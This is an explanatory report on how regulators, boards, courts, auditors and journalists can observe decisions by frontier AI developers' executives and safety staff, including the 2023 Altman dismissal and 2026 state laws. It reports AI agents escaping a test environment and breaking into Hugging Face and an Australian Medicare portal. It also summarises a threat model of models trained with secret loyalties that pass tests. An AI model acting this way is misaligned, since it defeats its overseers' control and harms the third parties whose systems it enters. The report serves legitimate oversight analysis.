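# Transparency of AI developers' executives and safety staff to outside overseers

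## Who is being observed, by whom, and what can be seen

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At each one, a few people decide which models to train, how long to test them, when to release them and what to say publicly about the results. Some are executives, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers with authority over training, release, spending and public statements. Others are safety staff, who assess the company's risks, build its safeguards or advise on whether to proceed. An outside overseer is a person or body, such as a regulator or a court, that examines the company and is not under the executives' command. The executives and safety staff are transparent to the extent that an overseer can find out what they knew, what they decided and why.

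Much of the writing on AI transparency concerns models rather than the people who develop them. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists three kinds of information that good governance needs, all about the model: what it can do, whether it behaves as its developer intends, and what effects it has on the world. Yet one of the paper's main reasons for involving outsiders is that developers might misrepresent what they know, which no test of a model would reveal. Tobacco companies did this for roughly fifty years while holding data on the harm their products caused.

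### The people who decide

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, staff test a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group judges how dangerous the model's capabilities are and whether the safeguards suffice, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. Above them, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The Decoder reported in 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could also delay a release.

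So the person the group advises also picks its members. This is normal for an advisory committee, but an outsider who hears that "our safety group reviewed this" should not assume the review was independent.

The procedure is also changing. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework, a month after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still named both the advisory group and the board committee. But OpenAI wrote only that it "may" review its determinations with the group, so readers cannot tell which determinations the group saw.

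The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints a majority of its directors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much its model adds to the danger that other companies' models already create.

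Safety staff know at first hand what executives heard before deciding, which makes them especially useful witnesses for an overseer. But a risk assessor who softens a finding or leaves out a failed test may affect a release as much as any executive does. An overseer therefore has reason both to question safety staff about their superiors and to check the staff's own work. Their employer also watches what they tell outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that they broke rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns; the researchers wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The Romanian agency Mediafax (2026), in *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță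 riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, reports that OpenAI accused them of passing information to an outside review group, among others, without following the proper procedure.

### Four things an outsider might see

An outside overseer may try to observe four things. The first is the model itself, including its test scores, its failures and its behaviour under attack. The second is the written procedure, which sets out who should review what before a release. The third is the particular decision, including who approved the model, when, and on what evidence. The fourth, and the hardest to reach, is a person's reasons and conduct, such as whether an executive read the report, what worried them and what they told the board.

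Written procedures are now fairly easy to find. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that publish one, in an edition that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. The procedures vary in how closely they identify individuals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, assigns responsibility for managing risk to two legal entities, one American and one Irish, in its chapter on the subject. Senior posts such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel appear elsewhere, in a list of who may propose changes to the document.

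Particular decisions are much harder to see. The decision record consists of the documents and messages that show who decided what, on what evidence and over whose objections. OpenAI promises to keep parts of such a record. Under its Preparedness Framework it documents the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and under the newer framework it writes down a justification for accepting the risk. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but reserves the right to redact or summarise it. These commitments do not include recording that a member of the advisory group disagreed. According to GovAI, Anthropic's Risk Reports go beyond test results and give the company's own account of why it is continuing development and deployment.

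By the summer of 2026, the US government was evaluating frontier models before their release, but outsiders could know that officials had examined a model without knowing what had satisfied them or who at the company had argued for waiting. In July, *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), pointed readers to a TechCrunch article on the lack of transparency in how officials evaluated and approved models such as OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable. Some of the best evidence about an executive's thinking came from a leaked memo obtained by The Information. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in the memo that a limited rollout was not the company's preferred long-term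 arrangement. When the government later reviewed Astra, a model that OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability, Altman publicly called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

### Who controls the view

Outsiders get their information in four main ways, and the useful question about each is who chooses what they see.

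Disclosure gives the developer the most control, because the developer selects and writes the information it hands over or publishes. In testimony, the questioner picks the subject, but the witness still picks the words and can fail to remember. Inspection goes further, because the overseer chooses at least part of what to look at, such as particular files or a certain week's messages. With continuous presence, the overseer stays inside the company for a period, as embedded evaluators do, and can notice things that nobody decided to show.

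This ranking is rough. An on-site evaluator who can't read internal messages may learn less than a lawyer who asks one good question under a court order. Anderljung and colleagues offer a better test than an arrangement's label: who selects and pays the examiners, who sets the questions and methods, who grants access, and who decides what happens to the findings. They argue that whoever grants access can in effect veto the whole exercise. In April, Anthropic (2026) changed its policy so that the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. This gives executives less control over the selection, although the trust is itself part of Anthropic's governance.

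### Seeing, punishing and stopping

Transparency means only that somebody can see what people do. Accountability requires somebody who can demand an explanation and impose a consequence, such as a fine or a dismissal, and control is the power to stop an action.

Inspection does not necessarily give overseers control, though people often assume it does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed US framework in which a government centre would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway.

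In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a directive from the Commerce Department. About two weeks later, reports emerged that the government would approve OpenAI's early customers one by one, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. If the reports are right, officials had real control over who got the model, and the public could see very little of it.

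Overseers who have influence but no binding power are harder to classify. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) draw on their experience as members of the board that Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board has issued more than 200 rulings on individual posts, which Meta must obey. Meta may decline the board's recommendations, but by the board's own count it has adopted about 75% of more than 300, in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious stake in the model they recommend, but the figures suggest that advice can have some influence when the company has to answer it publicly.

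### The overseers compared

Directors are a borderline case. They legally stand above the chief executive, whom they can dismiss, and they can demand any document and question anyone on the staff. They answer to shareholders or to the mission of a non-profit parent, and courts can hold them to their duties. But they belong to the company, the chief executive is often one of them, and most of what they read comes from management. A body that appoints directors can itself be opaque. In July 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, Yoshino and Lemos complained that the agreement governing the trust that appoints directors there was not public, and that shareholders kept poorly understood powers to override the trust.

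A regulator can compel whatever its statute allows, which may be anything on the company's premises or only an annual form. It answers to the government or legislature that created it, and to the courts if it exceeds its powers. Courts have the strongest tools for investigating a particular decision, because a judge can order a company to hand over messages and make executives testify under oath. But courts act only after someone brings a case, which is usually after the harm has occurred. They also cannot see most confidential legal advice. Judges answer to higher courts and to the law.

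Legislatures can summon witnesses and documents, and their members answer to voters. In the United States, committees exercise that power, so one member cannot use it alone. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (IBTimes UK, 2026) recounts that Representative Greg Casar said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees" after the news site Axios reported on staff fears in November 2026. Getting their testimony would require willing witnesses or a subpoena.

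Contracted evaluators can compel only what their contract provides. They answer to the client and to their own boards and funders, so the terms of access and publication matter a great deal. Journalists have no power to compel disclosure and depend on people who choose to talk. They answer to editors, readers and libel law. For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, and several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is good evidence that such a view exists inside the companies, but weaker evidence about any one decision, since the sources are anonymous and she published no decision record. On a smaller scale, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports a change in who led OpenAI's preparedness work, based on a LinkedIn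 profile and a spokesperson's replies.

The public sees what other outside observers pass on and what the company publishes. People can respond as customers, investors and voters, but they cannot require anyone to answer their questions.

### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer named Tamarack plans to release a model on a Thursday. Its procedure calls for three weeks of staged attacks on the software that monitors for misuse, but the testers get nine days. The monitor misses 14 of 200 attacks, or 7%, and the safety lead had set a limit of 2%. She writes a two-page memo asking for a delay.

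Tamarack's chief executive has heard that a competitor will launch the following Monday. He telephones the safety lead, listens for ten minutes and decides to go ahead, promising to improve the monitor later. Afterwards he sends one message, "Risk accepted, shipping Thursday." Tamarack then publishes a summary reporting that the monitor stopped 93% of staged attacks, the safety lead reviewed the results, and leadership judged the remaining risk acceptable.

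Every statement in the summary is true. And if Tamarack's rules resemble OpenAI's, the chief executive was entitled to accept the risk.

Economists use principal-agent theory to study situations in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. They distinguish hidden information from hidden action. Hidden information is something relevant that the agent knows and the principal does not, such as the 2% limit and the shortened test here. Hidden action is something the agent does, or fails to do, where the principal cannot observe it. An overseer may be unable to tell, for example, whether the chief executive read the memo before he rang, or whether the testers tried hard in their nine days. An overseer who gets the files can learn much of the hidden information. Hidden action leaves fewer traces, and results are a poor guide to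 it, because a careless release may do no visible harm for months, or ever.

The chief executive is the board's agent, and the safety lead is the chief executive's agent, so she too could slant what she reports upwards. The public is a principal only in a loose sense, because nobody at Tamarack has a contract with it, but the public does bear part of the risk.

| Overseer | What it sees on release day | What it could get later |
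|---|---|---|
| Directors | The summary and management's briefing; the memo only if someone passes it up | The memo, the message, and both people's accounts |
| Regulator | The summary and any filing the law requires | The memo and test logs, if its statute reaches internal documents |
| Court | Nothing, until someone brings a case | The memo, the message and sworn accounts of the call, where relevant to the case |
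| Legislature | The summary | Documents and public testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena |
| Contracted evaluator | The model and its own test results; perhaps the nine-day limit | Whatever else its contract allows |
| Journalist | The summary | The memo, if someone leaks it |
| Public | The summary | Whatever the others publish |

There is no written record of the call itself. Only two people can describe it, and one works for the other, so an overseer who wants to know why Tamarack did not wait depends heavily on whether the safety lead feels able to answer.

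## Why outsiders want to see the people who decide

An outside tester could have measured the 7% miss rate of Tamarack's monitor without interviewing anyone. Asking to read the safety lead's memo, or to question her about the telephone call, goes further and needs its own justification. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A few people at each frontier developer make choices that put others at risk.
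2. Those people's incentives can diverge from the public's interest.
3. Neither the models nor the published policies reveal the choices.
4. Outsiders who can see the choices can correct bad ones, or deter them.

The third premise is most worth checking against cases, because someone who rejects it can accept the others and still think that testing models is enough.

### Choices and incentives

A chief executive may have the final say over a release and still have little real choice. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and suppliers of computing power who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. If that is right, any chief executive would do much the same, and outsiders would learn little from watching the current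 one.

Such pressure still leaves many decisions open. It may explain why Tamarack releases its model this month and not next year, but it doesn't determine whether the testers get nine days or twenty-one, or whether the board hears about the safety lead's memo.

Two former directors of OpenAI have argued from experience that incentives do diverge. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic about its unusual structure, in which a non-profit controlled a profit-making subsidiary, but came to believe that self-governance could not reliably withstand profit incentives. They are hardly neutral, since both had lost a fight with the company's chief executive.

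A developer's interest in its own survival isn't enough to protect the public, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $850 billion can earn $5 billion from a release that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the gain, but the company's own expected loss is only $0.85 billion. An honest executive who looked only at the company's accounts would go ahead. The figures are invented, and real executives care about more than the accounts, but the public can end up worse off even if nobody is wicked or careless.

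### Would testing and liability be enough?

Someone can want strict regulation of AI and see no need to observe executives. Building inspectors check the wiring without asking what the builder was thinking. A government could likewise test every model before release and make the developer pay for any harm the model does. If developers had to pay in full, executives would have good reason to take care, and nobody would need to know what they said in private. Staff could also argue freely without wondering who might read their messages.

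Holding a company liable for harm works well when the harm is visible, traceable to a particular model and small enough for the company to pay for. No court can collect $10 trillion from a company worth $850 billion. Penalties for violations that haven't yet hurt anyone could fill some of the gap, but they would have to be much larger than they are now. The maximum under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

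Testing has a different weakness because outsiders examine only the models a developer hands over. In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Pre-release tests of the public models would not have covered the agent.

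Liability also tends to bring executives' conduct back under scrutiny. Unless the law makes a developer pay regardless of fault, a claimant has to show what the company knew and what it did about it, and will ask for the messages that this approach was supposed to leave private.

### Commitments that executives can change

Outsiders can read what executives have promised in a published policy, but the executives can rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its central pledge to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds.

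Gallagher, whose organisation, The Midas Project, tracks and often criticises changes to such policies, relays the reasons two people at Anthropic gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

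These are serious reasons. A pledge that tempts people to misread their own test results may be worse than no pledge, and a company that pauses alone might let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic also made the change publicly, so anyone could compare the two versions. But outsiders could not see from the old policy's text the pressure that Karnofsky later described, and they have to take his word that the company's judgements stayed sound. To check, they would need to know who argued for what when a model came close to a threshold.

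Executives can also reinterpret a policy without changing its wording. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that seemed to call for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Outsiders can't tell from the text whether OpenAI's staff had always read it that way or someone proposed the reading once a launch date was at stake.

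A Google release in the same month raised a similar question. An updated "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that users had already been running the new model. Outsiders could suspect this from the public scores, but they could not tell from them what the people at Google who approved the launch believed they were releasing.

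Outsiders can sometimes spot a problem from published material alone, without talking to anyone at the company. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the same test, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

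### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Directors have more access to a chief executive than any regulator does, so the 2023 dispute at OpenAI tests how much even a well-placed overseer can see. On 17 November, the board removed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job, but gave no examples. By 21 November, the company had decided to take him back. Toner and McCauley left the board.

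On 8 December, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. When they finished in March 2024, the company published a summary but not the report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

In that summary, OpenAI said that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal. The lawyers found that it had not been caused by concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

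WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the old board's reasons, which means the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he lacked candour. This does not establish that they were right, and the summary has no finding on whether any particular thing he told them was true.

Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, but he and his colleagues expressed full confidence in Altman. Taylor and Larry Summers, who chaired the committee, later rejected Toner and McCauley's account and said they had found Altman highly forthcoming. In 2024, outsiders had opposite accounts of Altman from two groups of directors and no documents to help them decide which to believe.

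### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Some of the evidence came out two years later, through a lawsuit about something else. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024, alleging that it had improperly abandoned its charitable purpose for profit. Several of the people involved in the 2023 dispute testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Toner testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than any single event.

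McCauley, who served on OpenAI's board, said that the company's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The most specific claim came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Unlike a general complaint about candour, this is a claim an overseer could check by asking the lawyers what they had advised and when.

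Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also told jurors that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls the deployment one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. This seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the cause. Both could be right if the directors were less concerned about the danger in India than about what they had been told. WilmerHale's full report might show which concerned them more.

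Altman denied the accusations and told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He put some of the conflict down to misunderstandings. There are also reasons to be cautious about the other side. Musk owns a competing AI company, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had all voted to dismiss Altman, and Campbell conceded under questioning that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The exhibits included a text message that Murati sent Altman while he was out of office, "Sam this is very bad", which circulated widely as a joke but is not evidence of whether he was candid.

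Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was judging assumed facts, but the principle does not depend on his opinion. A reckless decision can turn out well, and the person who made it will go on to make other decisions, so testing models may not be enough.

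On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said substantial evidence supported the finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) explains that the jurors answered only the questions about deadlines and did not rule on the allegations.

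Musk said that he would appeal the case about OpenAI's charitable purpose to the Ninth Circuit. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes a separate appeal that xAI had already brought there over trade secrets. In the charitable-purpose case, the judgment is for OpenAI, but the core claims remain untested. The jury made no finding on whether Altman misled Murati or the board.

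Two and a half years after the board dispute, the public got sworn testimony about a release decision because a billionaire with a grievance could pay for a lawsuit. Without his lawsuit, most of what the testimony revealed would probably have stayed private.

### How long outsiders waited in 2026

Outsiders can compare delays in reporting incidents more easily than claims about candour, if they separate the date of an event, the date the company learned of it and the date it told others. Those dates show whether a company took months to notice a breach because its monitoring was poor, or noticed the breach and chose to report it late.

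| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Australian government notified on 10 September; public told on 23 September |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July at the latest | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed them |
| Google's May case | May | By September at the latest | September, when Google confirmed it after press reports |

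The OpenAI case is the best documented. Its agent was researching medical spending when it got into the portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. The company discovered the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident, and Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 84 days after the breach. It may not have known about the breach for roughly the first eight weeks, but it knew for the last four and had not told the agency.

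OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating first so that it could give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Accuracy is a respectable motive, but it fits badly with how OpenAI delivered the news, in a five-paragraph email to an inbox for tips from the public.

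Australian officials were also slow. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

People know about the officials' delays in such detail because a senator asked for the records, and on 23 November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Because these are the government's records, they show the minute an agency in Canberra began to deal with a notice, but they can't show who at OpenAI decided to hold back the notice in August, or whether anyone there objected.

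The other two cases support weaker conclusions. The gap between event and disclosure was about three to four months for Anthropic and about four for Google, but the dates aren't enough to tell how much of that time passed before the company noticed the problem and how much passed while it waited to disclose it. Anthropic disclosed its case itself, while Google confirmed its case only after journalists had reported it. That is a real difference in conduct, but three incidents are too few to rank the companies.

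A law requiring companies to report a breach within, say, three days of discovering it would probably help a good deal, and it might seem simpler than observing people. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). But the deadline would depend on when the company discovered the breach, and an official who doubted the company's date would need its internal messages to establish the real one.

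### Hidden loyalties

A more speculative argument for observing executives is that they might use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out this argument. Until now, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them could refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that obstacle for whoever controlled the systems.

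One route they describe is a secret loyalty. Someone with authority over training has a model built to serve that person's interests while appearing to serve its users. The model behaves normally in tests, and companies and government agencies adopt it, perhaps including the armed forces. It may also help train later models that inherit its loyalty. It acts on that loyalty only when it has an opportunity.

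The leaders of these companies have had similar worries about each other. Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control artificial general intelligence. He said that when they asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI after he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

A well-hidden loyalty would be hard to catch by testing a model's behaviour, because testers would have to guess what triggers it. But installing one takes human decisions and computing work. Somebody has to ask for it, choose the training data, start the run and get it past whoever reviews it. An overseer who can see who ordered each training run, and for what stated purpose, has a chance of noticing a run that nobody can explain. The worry about hidden loyalties is also part of the case for the most ambitious proposals,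 which would open nearly all frontier research to the public.

Auditors with access to a model's internal workings and training data might find a hidden loyalty without watching executives or knowing who put it there. Outsiders who watched only executives would miss a loyalty planted by a junior engineer or a foreign intruder, and a plotter would be unlikely to write the plan down.

Misconduct by a leader is hardest to catch when AI systems do the engineering, because the leader needs no human accomplice and an overseer has no witness to interview. A decision record would then have to include executives' instructions to AI systems as well as to staff. This could happen, but the possibility is not evidence about any present executive. It does suggest that outsiders should be able to examine how a developer is run before AI systems take over most of the work, while there are still engineers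 who could answer their questions.

### Whether seeing leads to correction

Overseers who see a problem may still be unable to fix it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors believed they had seen enough to dismiss Altman and used their legal power to do so, but the company reversed the decision within four days.

A defender of transparency could say that too few people had seen the evidence. The board gave the main interested parties no warning and the public no examples, so staff and investors had to choose sides on trust. That is partly right, but Sutskever's conduct suggests that people also needed a workable way to act on the evidence. He had collected much of it himself, yet he signed a letter calling for Altman's return because he feared that OpenAI would otherwise collapse.

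Deterrence is harder to judge from cases like these, because a breach or lie that someone decided against leaves no record. Executives who expect outsiders to read their messages might decide more carefully, or they might just move more of their discussions to the phone.

The Medicare breach is a better example of correction. After Albanese made it public, OpenAI sent Kwon to Sydney to apologise, promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, and extended its search for other breaches back to November 2025. The Australian government set up a task force and gained a stronger argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. But OpenAI is searching its own records, so for now Australian officials depend on the company to tell them what else it finds.

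## What developers must disclose about who decides

A law can require a frontier developer to disclose a procedure, a decision or the person responsible. At Tamarack, the procedure was the three weeks of staged attacks, the decision was to release the model after nine days, and the person responsible was the chief executive. A company could publish its full procedure without revealing what it decided or who decided it.

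By December 2026, several laws required developers to publish their procedures. Duties covering the decisions themselves were less common, and many of these took effect later, kept the results confidential, or had only been proposed in bills. Rules requiring an executive to sign for a particular decision were rarer still, and the best-known examples come from banking and company accounts.

### California and New York

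California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Their central duty, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill, is to write, implement and "clearly and conspicuously" publish a frontier AI framework. The developer must describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. It doesn't have to name who approves these decisions, so a framework in which "senior leadership" reviews the results would probably comply.

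Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. The report comes closer to revealing a decision, but the developer writes the summary itself. Tamarack's summary would meet most of this requirement.

An overseer may get more use out of SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its own framework. Tamarack told the public that the safety lead had reviewed the results but left out that she had asked for a delay. California's attorney general could argue that this was misleading, and Tamarack could defend itself by showing that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But someone would first have to tell the attorney general about the memo, since SB 53 gives no agency a routine right to inspect a developer's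 files.

Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days (LegiPlex, 2025). The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a breach like the one at the Australian Medicare portal, which hurt nobody, would not qualify on that ground. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public can't obtain through a records request.

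Earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but SB 53 left them out. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the resulting regime "foundational but limited". That seems fair, because SB 53 gives outsiders a written standard for judging a company but few ways to find out whether the company met it.

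New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53, so large developers must publish and follow a framework, file disclosures with the state and report incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. When Hochul first signed the Act in December 2025, she announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

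The choice of regulator may matter more than any of this. The amended Act gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the New York Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules already require a firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security to sign an annual statement about compliance. If it wrote a similar rule for AI developers, a named executive at each developer would be accountable to New York for its framework. Developers might well dispute whether the Act authorizes such a rule.

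### Audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

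An audit can expose a decision that broke a developer's framework, because the auditor compares what the developer promised with what it did. If Tamarack promised three weeks of attacks in its framework, an auditor who saw the test logs should find that the attacks lasted only nine days. But the same auditor might report full compliance if the framework let the chief executive shorten any test at his discretion. Developers who expect an audit therefore have some reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises. The audit may also come many months after the release.

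Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted version of the audit report and keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is in use plus five years, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). The long retention period is valuable to a court or legislature that investigates after something has gone wrong. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports that developers must also notify the state's emergency management agency and attorney general of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

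Two California bills from 2025 take different approaches to who may audit AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would gain a defence in later lawsuits over harm from its model. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct.

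### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. It has three tiers of requirements. Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to examine it continuously.

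The compliance auditor would get timely access to the records, systems and personnel reasonably needed for the audit. The audit report must describe every material deviation from the framework and explain its rationale. At Tamarack, the report would cover the shortened test and the chief executive's reason for it if the framework had promised a three-week test. The auditor must also assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. An auditor who took "empowerment" seriously would check whether the safety lead had the authority to stop the release or could only comment on it in a memo.

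The verification organisation has a harder job, because it judges whether the framework and the company's governance are adequate, even if the company follows its own rules perfectly. It would work in the following sequence:

1. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same moment, so executives cannot soften the text before officials see it.
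2. Within 14 days, the developer describes in writing what it will correct.
3. Within a further seven days, the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
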